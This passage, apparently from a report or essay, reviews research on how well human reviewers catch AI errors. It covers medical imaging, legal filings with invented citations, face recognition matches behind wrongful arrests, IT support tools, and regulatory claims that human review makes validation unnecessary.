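An ordinary AI with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided baseline. A biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not make up for the loss. The clinicians were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judging the kind of patient they treat, so a lack of medical knowledge probably wasn't the cause. They may not have known how to interpret the highlighting used as an explanation. Highlighting can show where a model found its evidence without showing why that evidence is bad, so clinicians have to work that out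 themselves. Jabbour argues that developers need better tools for explaining a model's reasons in terms clinicians can understand.

The drop in the clinicians' accuracy also supports the idea that Xu's doctors had little accuracy to lose. Choosing among three common conditions is much easier than naming a skin disease from a photograph, so Jabbour's clinicians presumably had more right answers that the AI could lead them to change. Because the tasks and AI systems differed, this comparison is only suggestive.

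### Explanations for specialists

Specialists should be better placed to judge an explanation, and some experiments suggest that they benefit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy using AI without explanations and 82.7% with them. Explanations improved the accuracy of 34 dermatologists, reduced it for 20 and made no difference for 22. An earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that explanations made dermatologists more confident and more trusting of the AI. Greater trust is useful when the AI is right, but it doesn't help dermatologists catch errors.

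Heat maps have a weaker record. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw GPT-4 reason step by step towards a diagnosis were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation. Xu's primary care doctors, by contrast, seemed to do best with the bare diagnosis.

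Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. But accuracy would also have increased if the reasoning had persuaded them to accept more of GPT-4's right answers. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, in 16 of the 20 cases rather than 15. That extra right answer could account for up to five points of the 7.2-point increase in accuracy.

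A third group of radiologists saw a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. The list included the right diagnosis in 16 cases, as often as the step-by-step reasoning did, but GPT-4 ranked it first in only 13. These radiologists were only 2.5 points more accurate than those working without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Even when the list included the right diagnosis, they had to pick it out from four others that also came with justifications.

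## Why expertise does not carry over to other fields

In Gaube's experiment, radiologists were much better than other doctors at telling wrong advice from right, although both groups had years of medical training. *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay credited to Stein and three AI tools, gives a common explanation: experts keep the skills they need to detect a machine's errors, while other people never had those skills.

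The claim about experts is too strong, because the pilots who shut down a healthy engine had the skills and did not use them. The claim about outsiders is more plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from psychology research that did not involve AI.

### What a specialist knows

A radiologist who has read thousands of chest X-rays has learned patterns, and can recognise two crossing ribs without having to work it out. The radiologist also knows the alternatives, such as a nipple or a healed fracture, that could explain a small round shadow, and roughly how common each one is (its base rate). Radiologists also know traps, such as the harmless features that most often look like disease. Knowing the patterns and traps mainly helps a reviewer notice an error, while knowing the alternatives and base rates helps the reviewer find a better answer.

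Much of what psychologists know about stored patterns comes from chess. In the 1940s, Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly identified the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered them. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon tested players' memory. After looking at a position from a real game for a few seconds, a master could put far more of the pieces back in place than a beginner could. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage almost disappeared.

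Masters therefore relied on recognising familiar groups of pieces, not simply on better memories. A random board contains few of these groups, so in Chase and Simon's experiment the skill did not carry over even to the same pieces on the same board. Chase and Simon estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn.

Patterns from a neighbouring field can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* describes nurses in newborn intensive care who could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. Researchers who questioned the nurses about particular cases found that they relied on a range of signs, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A doctor used to adult patients could therefore mistake a sign of infection in a newborn for a sign of health.

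### When intuition is reliable

Daniel Kahneman ran experiments on the errors of intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein studied how fire commanders make good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree about experts, but in a joint 2009 article they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

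A burning building usually shows signs that it is about to collapse, so a commander who has attended many fires can learn to recognise the signs. Share prices offer no such signs, because a price already reflects any public information that could predict it. A trader's hunch therefore deserves less trust than a commander's, however long the trader has worked.

Bad feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

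Chest X-rays meet the condition of regularity for everyone who reads them, since a collapsed lung looks much the same to a radiologist and an emergency doctor. But the two doctors differ in the practice and feedback they get. An emergency doctor who misses a small collapse and sends the patient home may never hear about the mistake and so never learn from it. This fits Gaube's finding that more years in practice were associated with greater accuracy among radiologists but not among the other doctors, though the experiment did not measure feedback.

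The same reasoning applies within a profession. Kahneman and Klein call expertise "fractionated" when people are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, and believe this is the rule. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. An auditor appointed to review an AI's fraud warnings may therefore lack the relevant skill.

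### Overclaiming

People outside a field could make up for gaps in their knowledge by recognising them and asking for help, but whether they do depends on how well they judge what they know. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) studied overclaiming, which is claiming to know things that do not exist.

In one experiment, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Three of the terms, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit", were made up. People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the made-up terms, whatever their actual knowledge. The researchers warned another group of 49 people that some terms would be made up, but those who considered themselves knowledgeable still claimed more familiarity with the made-up terms.

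Another experiment tested whether feeling like an expert causes overclaiming. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, participants took an easy geography quiz, a hard one or none. Those who took the easy quiz thought they knew more about geography and were more likely to say they knew towns that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon.

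The 2015 studies found that people who thought they knew a lot about biology overclaimed about biology in particular, so the results do not show that a distinguished surgeon will overclaim about law. Whether a cardiologist overclaims about chest X-rays may therefore depend on whether the cardiologist sees them as a separate field or as part of medicine in general. If so, the risk would be greatest in neighbouring fields, where professionals are most likely to consider themselves competent.

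Feeling like an expert and being one have opposite effects on overclaiming, which means claiming to know about things that do not exist. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, combined 17 of their own studies and found that people who knew more about a topic overclaimed less. The journal, OBHDP (2024), describes this protection as modest. The reviewer most at risk would be someone who is confident but knows little about the task, as a senior professional from another field may be. However, these studies did not test reviewing, and claiming to have heard of a made-up term is very different from approving a made-up diagnosis.

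### Epistemic trespassing

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) argues in *Epistemic Trespassing* that experts who judge matters outside their field are usually making a mistake, even if they happen to be right. He gives the example of Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Researchers tested this and found no such effect.

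According to Ballantyne, an expert in a field has enough evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser passes judgement on those questions while lacking the evidence, the skill or both. Ballantyne objects to people holding confident opinions in other fields, but not to their exploring them. Once people realise that a question calls for evidence or skills they do not have, they should become less confident, unless they have a good reason to think the gap does not matter.

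Ballantyne considers three such reasons. The other field might have nothing useful to contribute, as with astrology, but outsiders are poor judges of that. The trespasser's own evidence might settle the question, but then it is hard to explain why informed people still disagree. Or the trespasser's skills might transfer to the new field.

A cardiologist who reviews an AI's chest X-ray readings is relying on expertise in one field carrying over to another, and the research on such transfer is not encouraging. In one experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve a puzzle about warfare with the same underlying structure. In another, researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number, applying a skill that worked in mathematics lessons where it made no sense.

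Skills transfer when the new task has the same structure as the old one and people know the principle behind it. Boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than others when experimenters changed the depth of an underwater target they were shooting at with an air gun. But experts working outside their field seldom know whether the new field shares the structure of their own. Ballantyne adds that they have no record of good judgement there to reassure them.

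Even good habits of thought require knowledge of the subject. Professionals in many fields learn to ask what else could explain the evidence. A cardiologist can ask this about a shadow on the lung, but needs a radiologist's knowledge of the possible causes to answer it.

Ballantyne expects trespassers to be unaware of all this because of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know little about a subject to overrate their grasp of it. This happens because judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing one.

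### In defence of crossing fields

Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, replies that Ballantyne treats fields as more separate than they are. Watson, a clinical ethicist, describes a cancer specialist who recommends a bone marrow transplant. The blood specialist in charge of the patient rejects the advice because the patient cannot absorb enough nutrition to qualify. The blood specialist has good reason to overrule an expert on cancer treatment, because the objection comes from the area where their two fields overlap.

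Watson's argument is a convincing defence of some reviewers. An emergency doctor who has examined a patient may know that an AI's diagnosis cannot be right, whatever the X-ray looks like. But the argument justifies outsiders only on questions within their competence, and reading a faint shadow on an X-ray may not be one of them.

Watson also points to outsiders who succeed where specialists fail, but these successes are a poor guide to how well outsiders would review AI output. The drug company Eli Lilly posted 21 problems online that its chemists could not solve, and outsiders solved just over a third of them. Anyone could attempt the problems, so the solvers were the few people who happened to know something useful, whereas an organisation usually assigns an AI's output to whoever is on duty. Watson's evidence that teamwork reduces medical errors by around 20% is limited in a similar way,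 because outsiders on those teams work alongside specialists rather than replacing them.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers recognise, but only for people who know how and to whom to defer. Ballantyne similarly recommends working with someone from the other field. For a reviewer, that means asking a specialist, because deferring to the AI would defeat the purpose of the review.

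A more radical objection is that nobody has the right to decide where a field's boundaries lie. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks why philosophers of religion should own questions about God when clergy and sociologists study religion too. This objection is persuasive where nobody can establish who is right, but much less so for X-rays, because a CT scan can show whether a suspected nodule was there.

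### Familiarity with AI

A reviewer who does not know the subject might still know a lot about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, predicted that only people with the most background in AI would rely on it about as much as they should. They expected people with no background to distrust it and people with a little to rely on it too much.

The researchers tested this on 9,000 members of the public in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. In some rounds they got no suggestion. The researchers scored each person's AI background from quiz questions, use of AI and programming, and how much the person had heard about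 AI.

After adjustment for age, education and other factors, people with the lowest scores switched their answer after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for those with more background and fell to 16% at the top of the scale. This matches the predicted rise and fall, but the fall is uncertain because the 16% seems to come from extending the fitted curve to a score of 1, although nobody scored above 0.86. At 0.86, the published equation gives about 19%, roughly the same as for people with no background.

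The larger problem is that switching is not in itself an error, so the curve alone cannot show who relied on the AI too much. A separate analysis gives better evidence of this. Among people who had done badly in practice rounds, the share of switches that went from a wrong answer to a right one, rather than the reverse, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests that knowing about AI can help people choose which advice to take, at least when they are weak at the task.

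People who identified every practice aircraft correctly switched answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who identified none correctly. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for the junior military staff who would do this job, but five practice rounds don't give participants a specialist's experience. Most participants also knew very little about AI, and only 25 got full marks on both quiz questions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about real specialists in either aircraft or AI.

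### First impressions and trust

*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) compared the responses of 111 people with and without knowledge of insects. About half had studied entomology at university for at least a year. The rest knew little about insects, and most of them were computing students.

All participants reviewed the same 40 photographs of insects and similar creatures. Each photograph came with a name, supposedly chosen by an AI, and highlighting to show which features the AI had used. Nineteen of the names were right. Half the participants saw all the right names first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust in the system after every five photographs.

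The order made no significant difference to the people who knew little about insects. They trusted the system either way and greatly overestimated its accuracy. Most of them probably knew more about computers than the entomologists did, but that knowledge did not help them recognize when a butterfly had the wrong name.

The entomologists' trust depended heavily on what they saw first. Those who saw the correct names first began with high trust and lost it as the errors appeared. Trust began low among the 27 who saw the errors first, and it mostly stayed low even though every later name was correct. Only eight of them reported that their trust had risen. One noticed the improvement but said the earlier misidentifications "were too scandalous".

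The entomologists noticed the errors but did not always judge well how far to trust the AI. A specialist who finds several mistakes in the first week with a new tool may reject good output for months. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment lasted about 20 minutes and measured trust rather than decisions. Real tools also rarely make all their mistakes in one block.

### Testing the explanation

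Some evidence suggests that professionals can do better than lay people even outside their own field. Ballantyne describes a study in which historians and school pupils interpreted conflicting documents about a battle in the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other periods and places still outperformed the pupils because they too had learned to ask who wrote each document and why. Doctors outside radiology may likewise find it useful, when reading an X-ray, to know which diagnoses fit the patient's symptoms.

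A habit of doubt might transfer even further. Kahneman and Klein discuss a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half the students at the most selective American universities get this wrong, although checking takes seconds. The habit may also help with AI advice. Xu's primary care doctors who did better on puzzles of this sort were less likely to be right only in cases where the AI was right, though this is only a correlation.

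Confidence can mislead specialists as well as outsiders. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but his feeling of confidence persisted. In the ECG experiment, the cardiology trainees were more confident than the others even when they were dangerously wrong. Kahneman and Klein observe, however, that weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback, usually decline to judge matters outside their competence.

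Some parts of this explanation are better supported than others. Experiments with AI advice, or advice presented as coming from an AI, have shown that people trained in a task are often better at spotting wrong output. The idea that they do this by recognising stored patterns is inferred from research on chess players, nurses and fire commanders. The idea that outsiders fail to notice what they lack is also an inference. Nourani's participants who knew little about insects overestimated the AI, which is consistent with this, but the researchers did not ask them how well they thought they could check it.

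None of these experiments tested the same professionals with AI advice both inside and outside their own field. Researchers could, for example, show cardiologists wrong AI readings of ECGs and chest X-rays, and ask each time how sure they were. If the cardiologists caught fewer errors on the X-rays but felt just as sure, that would support the claims that their skill does not carry over and that they do not notice this. If they caught fewer but felt less sure, a hospital could ask them to pass cases they are unsure about to a radiologist.

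## Law, policing and office work

Most direct comparisons of specialists with other reviewers come from medicine, where a doctor usually has to judge an AI's output by eye. A lawyer, by contrast, can look up a court case that a chatbot has cited. A police officer comparing two photographs of a face can't look up whether they match, but bank records or witnesses may show that the suspect was somewhere else. An office worker may have to try an AI's suggestion to find out whether it works.

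### Invented court cases

In 2023, a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, as Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

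Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, as Hicks notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). In the United States, which the database covers best, about 60% of the 1,058 cases recorded by June involved self-represented people and about 40% involved lawyers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In October, the legal software vendor Vaquill found that 587 of 1,492 cases, or 39%, named a lawyer.

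These shares do not show whether lawyers make the mistake less often than other people, because the database does not record how many filings each group prepares with AI. It also contains only the fabrications that somebody noticed and a court wrote about.

Legal training helps less in spotting an invented case than one might expect. A radiologist can recognise two crossing ribs, but no lawyer knows all past cases, as Charlotin points out in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Lawyers therefore have to look up a cited case to find out whether it exists.

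Checking that a cited case exists is easy and requires no legal training. The non-profit Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, has a free tool that finds a case from its citation. A lawyer who files an invented case has therefore usually failed to check it, not lacked the ability to.

The Straits Times describes a lawyer in Louisiana whose law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a brief. The lawyer asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the brief, to correct the errors, then filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI. The lawyer had the training to check the brief and had been warned about fabricated quotations. Charlotin's database suggests that time pressure contributes to such cases.

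Recorded cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes this largely to better AI. If that is right, lawyers are submitting fewer fabrications because AI produces fewer, and their checking may not have improved.

Some legal errors take expertise to find. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors. Of these, 53% were cases that do not exist and 20% were false quotations, so anyone who looked up the source could have caught nearly three-quarters of them. Another 26% were misdescriptions of real cases. Catching these requires reading the judgment and understanding what the court decided, which is harder without legal training.

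Hicks describes errors that are harder still to catch. In research on AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. The cases cited in such a brief can all be real, so looking them up does not expose these errors. Hicks writes that catching a weak argument takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case. As models invent fewer citations, errors like these may make up a larger share of those that remain, and Charlotin's database would not record them.

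### Choosing a face from a computer's list

Face recognition software compares a photograph with a large database and often returns a list of the most similar faces instead of a single match. A person then decides whether any of them is the same individual.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, using real Australian passport photographs. Participants saw an applicant's picture above eight candidates that commercial software had picked from more than a million people. They had 18 seconds to choose the matching face or answer that none matched. Half the sets of eight contained an older photograph of the applicant.

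| Reviewers | Number | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Passport staff who use the software daily | 24 | 48.1% |
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |

The examiners had more training than the other passport staff and spent more of their day comparing faces in detail. Their advantage came from telling faces apart better, since the groups did not differ significantly in how readily they declared a match (the criterion). They picked the wrong face less often, but when the applicant was on the list, they were as likely as anyone else to answer that none of the faces matched.

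The passport staff checked about 60 such lists a day and had worked in the passport office for eight years on average, yet they did no better than untrained people. Accuracy was unrelated to years of service. The staff may have lacked the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider essential, because someone who approves a fraudulent application may never find out. White and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they cite experiments in which feedback made people better at matching faces.

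Other studies find that working in a job that involves checking faces does not by itself make people good at it. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) found in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* that passport officers comparing ID photographs with the people in front of them accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. *Selecting police super-recognisers* (2023) reports that groups of bank tellers, security staff, passport officers and police officers perform about as well as university students.

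The 2015 experiment had only seven examiners, and its software is now old. Better software is more likely to put the right person on the list, but a large database also contains many people who look alike, which makes the reviewer's choice harder. In the experiment, the applicant appeared on half the lists, but only about one passport application in 400 may be fraudulent. White and colleagues expect people to miss more matches when matches are that rare.

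More recent evidence supports the advantage of trained examiners. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) describes a professional test in which people judged whether 20 pairs of photographs showed the same person. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, 16 forensic examiners scored 91.0% and 106 novices scored 76.2%. The novices included 65 London police officers with no professional experience of comparing faces. Forensic laboratories, most of which had several people working on the answers, scored 97.4%.

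Some people have exceptional natural ability at this task. Towler and colleagues also tested 37 of these "super-recognisers", who scored 88.0%. But many of their errors were highly confident judgements that two different people were the same person, which could help to convict someone innocent. The examiners made no errors of this kind.

The examiners also needed time. They reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, compared with 1.1 hours for the super-recognisers. On a different test, examiners were no more accurate than students when they saw each pair for two seconds, and were more accurate only when they had 30 seconds. An examiner who has to rush may therefore be little better than an untrained officer.

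When software is very accurate, ordinary reviewers can make its results worse. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) followed earlier work by the same researchers, which found that people working with face-matching software did worse than the software alone because they overturned its right answers and missed its errors. In the 2024 study, people who trusted automation more gained more from the software, as one would expect when its advice is mostly right.

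Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave people answers from a face recognition system that made no mistakes on the test, but none of them were as accurate as the system. Those who saw the system's verdict but not its similarity score became more inclined to declare a match and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

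### An arrest that officers had reviewed

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at home in Southampton for a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. Officers held him for nearly ten hours.

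The safeguard was human review. Under national guidance, a match should guide an investigation and not serve as evidence, according to Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error*. Thames Valley Police defended the arrest by saying that officers had compared the images themselves. In a letter to Choudhury, quoted in Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, the force accepted that bias in the software might have led to the arrest, but cited the officers' own assessment in concluding that it was not racial profiling.

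White's experiment suggests why the officers' assessment was a weak safeguard. The software had searched about 19 million police photographs for the faces most like the burglar's, so any wrong match would probably look something like him. Choudhury says the burglar looked about ten years younger than him, with lighter skin and no beard, and that the officers who interviewed Choudhury laughed at the lack of resemblance. If so, people with no special training could see the difference, and whoever approved the arrest either looked too briefly or trusted the software too much.

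A face comparison also cannot replace other evidence. Even officers with no skill at comparing faces could have tested the match by asking where Choudhury was on the day of the burglary.

In November 2026, the police inspectorate HMICFRS reported in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced British investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a facial recognition match. Experienced investigators generally did, according to the inspectors' finding quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Experience seems to help by teaching investigators how much weight to give a match, even if it does not make them better at comparing faces.

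Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* describes a government survey of 779 users of the national police database. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not remember any training on face recognition in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users answered, so the figures for the whole service may differ.

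Two North Dakota police departments responded differently to the same facial recognition match, which linked a photograph from a fake identity card to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports that, according to her lawsuit, police in West Fargo declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match. Police in neighbouring Fargo obtained a warrant, and Lipps spent more than five months in detention before prosecutors dropped the case. According to the lawsuit, financial records would have placed her in Tennessee during the thefts. Fargo has acknowledged errors in the investigation, but a court has yet to test her full account.

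A written rule may not be enough to make officers look for other evidence. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the police may not arrest someone on an AI match alone. According to the complaint, the police department in that case already had a policy of treating matches only as leads.

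### Office workers outside their own jobs

Generative AI lets office workers attempt tasks that used to belong to other people, but they may not be able to tell when the result is bad. The best-known workplace experiment tested specialists. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 management consultants business tasks, with or without GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and produced better work. On a task designed to be beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without it. The model misled some consultants even though they had the relevant training.

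In a follow-up experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, research staff working without AI tended to propose technical ideas for products, while commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, both groups proposed a more even mixture. This suggests that AI can supply some of what another department knows, but the experiment measured the quality of ideas, not how well people caught the AI's errors.

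In 2025, Luca Vendraminelli and colleagues compared staff who produced articles for a British trading company's website with the company's marketing and technology staff. With AI, all three groups could plan an article about equally well. The marketing staff could also write one about as well as the website staff, but the technology staff could not, a limit the researchers called the GenAI wall. One explanation is that marketing staff know enough about writing for customers to improve on the AI's draft. If so, how far people are from their own field matters more than whether they are outside it.

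### Experience and aversion to advice

More experience can make people better judges of advice and also less willing to take it. Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, studied both effects among 153 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company. The workers had to resolve "tickets", requests for help with problems such as a lost password or a faulty server.

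The company had more than 7,000 sets of instructions for such problems. A new tool, built before today's language models, suggested which instructions fitted a ticket and could then carry them out. Each worker generally received four tickets to resolve by hand and nearly identical versions of them to resolve with the tool. The tool's first suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but the workers did not know this.

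| Experience in IT | Change in tickets resolved with the tool | Change on first encounters only |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 years | −21 points | −29 points |
| Over 3, up to 6 years | +16 | −1 |
| Over 6, up to 9 years | +20 | +21 |
| Over 9 years | −5 | +5 |

Allen and Choudhury conclude that workers with moderate experience benefit most. The right-hand column, which leaves out tickets that a worker had already seen in the other format, supports this less clearly because the gain for people with three to six years' experience disappears. The loss among the least experienced workers and the gain among those with six to nine years appear in both columns. Neither figure for the most experienced group is distinguishable from zero.

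The least experienced workers often could not tell whether a suggestion was right. They tended to give up on tickets that took their colleagues longer to resolve, and told the researchers they lacked the experience to know what to do. They may also have underestimated the tool, since they would have done well to defer to something that is right 90% of the time.

The most experienced workers also passed over good suggestions, but they gave up on easy tickets as often as hard ones. In interviews, they said that they understood how the company's systems depended on one another and that they would have to answer for any damage. One worried that running the wrong instructions could bring down an important server. Among the tickets that workers attempted with the tool, success rose with experience, which suggests that the most experienced workers could use its advice well. However, they chose which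 tickets to attempt, so this comparison may overstate their ability.

Feeling accountable therefore seems to have made these workers reject good advice, whereas among Mosier and Skitka's pilots it was associated with fewer errors. Allen and Choudhury counted only resolved tickets in their experiment, not whether workers avoided changes that might have damaged something else. Some of what they call aversion may therefore have been reasonable caution.

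Overall, the workers rejected about 37% of the tool's wrong first suggestions and 16% of its right ones, as calculated from the published figures. As a result, they chose the right instructions for 79.6% of tickets, although the tool's first suggestion was right for 90.2%. Only about 60 tickets came with a wrong first suggestion, too few to establish how the share of errors caught varied with experience.

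### Knowledge, effort and the means to check

Face matching shows the clearest effect of knowledge in these settings. All the groups in White's experiment saw the same kind of lists for 18 seconds, so extra time does not explain the examiners' lead of about 21 points. Natural talent may explain part of it, because people who are good with faces may be more likely to become examiners. The inexperienced IT workers also seem to have lacked knowledge, since they struggled most on the harder tickets.

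Time and incentives explain more of what went wrong in the courts than a lack of knowledge or skill does. The Louisiana lawyer could have avoided filing false quotations without knowing more law, and the police in Fargo could have looked at a suspect's bank records without being better at comparing faces. The veteran IT workers had an incentive to be careful, because they expected blame if the tool's advice caused damage. But effort and knowledge are hard to separate completely, since the facial examiners' skill did not help them when they had only two seconds.

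Expertise matters less when a reviewer can easily check an output against a source. Anyone can confirm that a court case exists, so an organisation could give that job to a clerk or to software. Judging whether the case supports the argument takes legal knowledge, and judging whether the argument serves the client takes a lawyer who knows the matter. These differences between jobs are only suggestive evidence, because no experiment gave the same people both easy-to-check and hard-to-check outputs.

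AI readings of medical images are usually hard to verify, more like face matches than legal citations, because a doctor cannot order a CT scan to check every mark on an X-ray.

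## The argument that human review makes validation unnecessary

If a doctor decides what to do about every mark that software makes on an X-ray, the software may seem to need little or no testing of its own. On this view, the software only advises, and the doctor rejects any wrong advice before making the decision, so an error does harm only if the doctor misses it.

The argument is appealing for three reasons. A test measures how a tool performed on past patients, whereas a doctor can examine the current one. Doctors also already take advice from textbooks and colleagues, which are sometimes wrong, and no regulator measures how often. Finally, if reviewers reliably catch mistakes, a poor tool mainly wastes their time.

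### What vendors claim

Axon, which makes police body cameras, sells Draft One, a tool that uses a language model to draft police reports from a camera's audio. Axon calls its approach "officer-in-the-loop" and states that the drafts "cannot be submitted without officer review and approval". Officers must fill in missing information and sign to confirm that the report is accurate. The *Draft One User Guide* warns that AI output may be inaccurate and makes users responsible for "carefully reviewing and verifying" it.

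Axon nevertheless tests Draft One. For one study, it had 24 outside experts each rate ten reports without knowing whether an officer had written them alone or with the tool. Two experts rated each report, which implies 120 reports in all. In *Reporting Live*, an interview about the product, an Axon representative says the team also measured mistakes and racial bias in the drafts, because a tool full of either "will never work".

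The study compared the quality of reports, not how many of the AI's mistakes officers correct. That number may be hard to obtain. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, concluded in a July 2025 investigation that there was no meaningful way to audit the use of Draft One. Axon's guide describes logs of when someone has used the tool, but according to EFF, no record shows whether the officer or the AI introduced an error in a report. Without such a record, a police department cannot tell from its own files how many errors its officers catch.

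Makers of medical decision support also emphasise supervision. In MedTech Spectrum's *Why Physician Oversight Will Define the Success of Agentic AI*, Neil Panchal, co-founder of the health technology company Longevitix, argues that AI should act as a clinical "resident", a supervised junior doctor, rather than be trusted without question. But residents have passed years of examinations before they treat anyone, so the comparison supports testing AI as well as supervising it.

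Neither company claims that review makes testing unnecessary. Manufacturers may more commonly use review as a reason to test less. In Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop*, a consultant who advises manufacturers writes that they have come to use the clinician as a crutch. They require a clinician to verify the output, which moves risk from the product to its users and keeps the product in a lower regulatory class. Hardian gives no figures for how often this happens, but it works with these companies and has little reason to exaggerate their faults.

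### The US exemption for decision support

In the United States, diagnostic software often counts as a medical device, and its maker may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions. The current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January with a minor correction. Exempt software has to meet four criteria:

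1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from tests or sensors, or patterns such as the trace of a heartbeat.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the recommendation.

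Software that marks nodules on X-rays fails the first criterion, so it remains a device even if a radiologist reviews every mark. Software that analyses mammograms, ECGs or photographs of skin disease fails it too. Most of the medical experiments described so far therefore involved tasks the exemption does not cover. The argument has more legal force for tools that work from written records. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary with a diagnosis. If the software also analyses the image, the rules apply.

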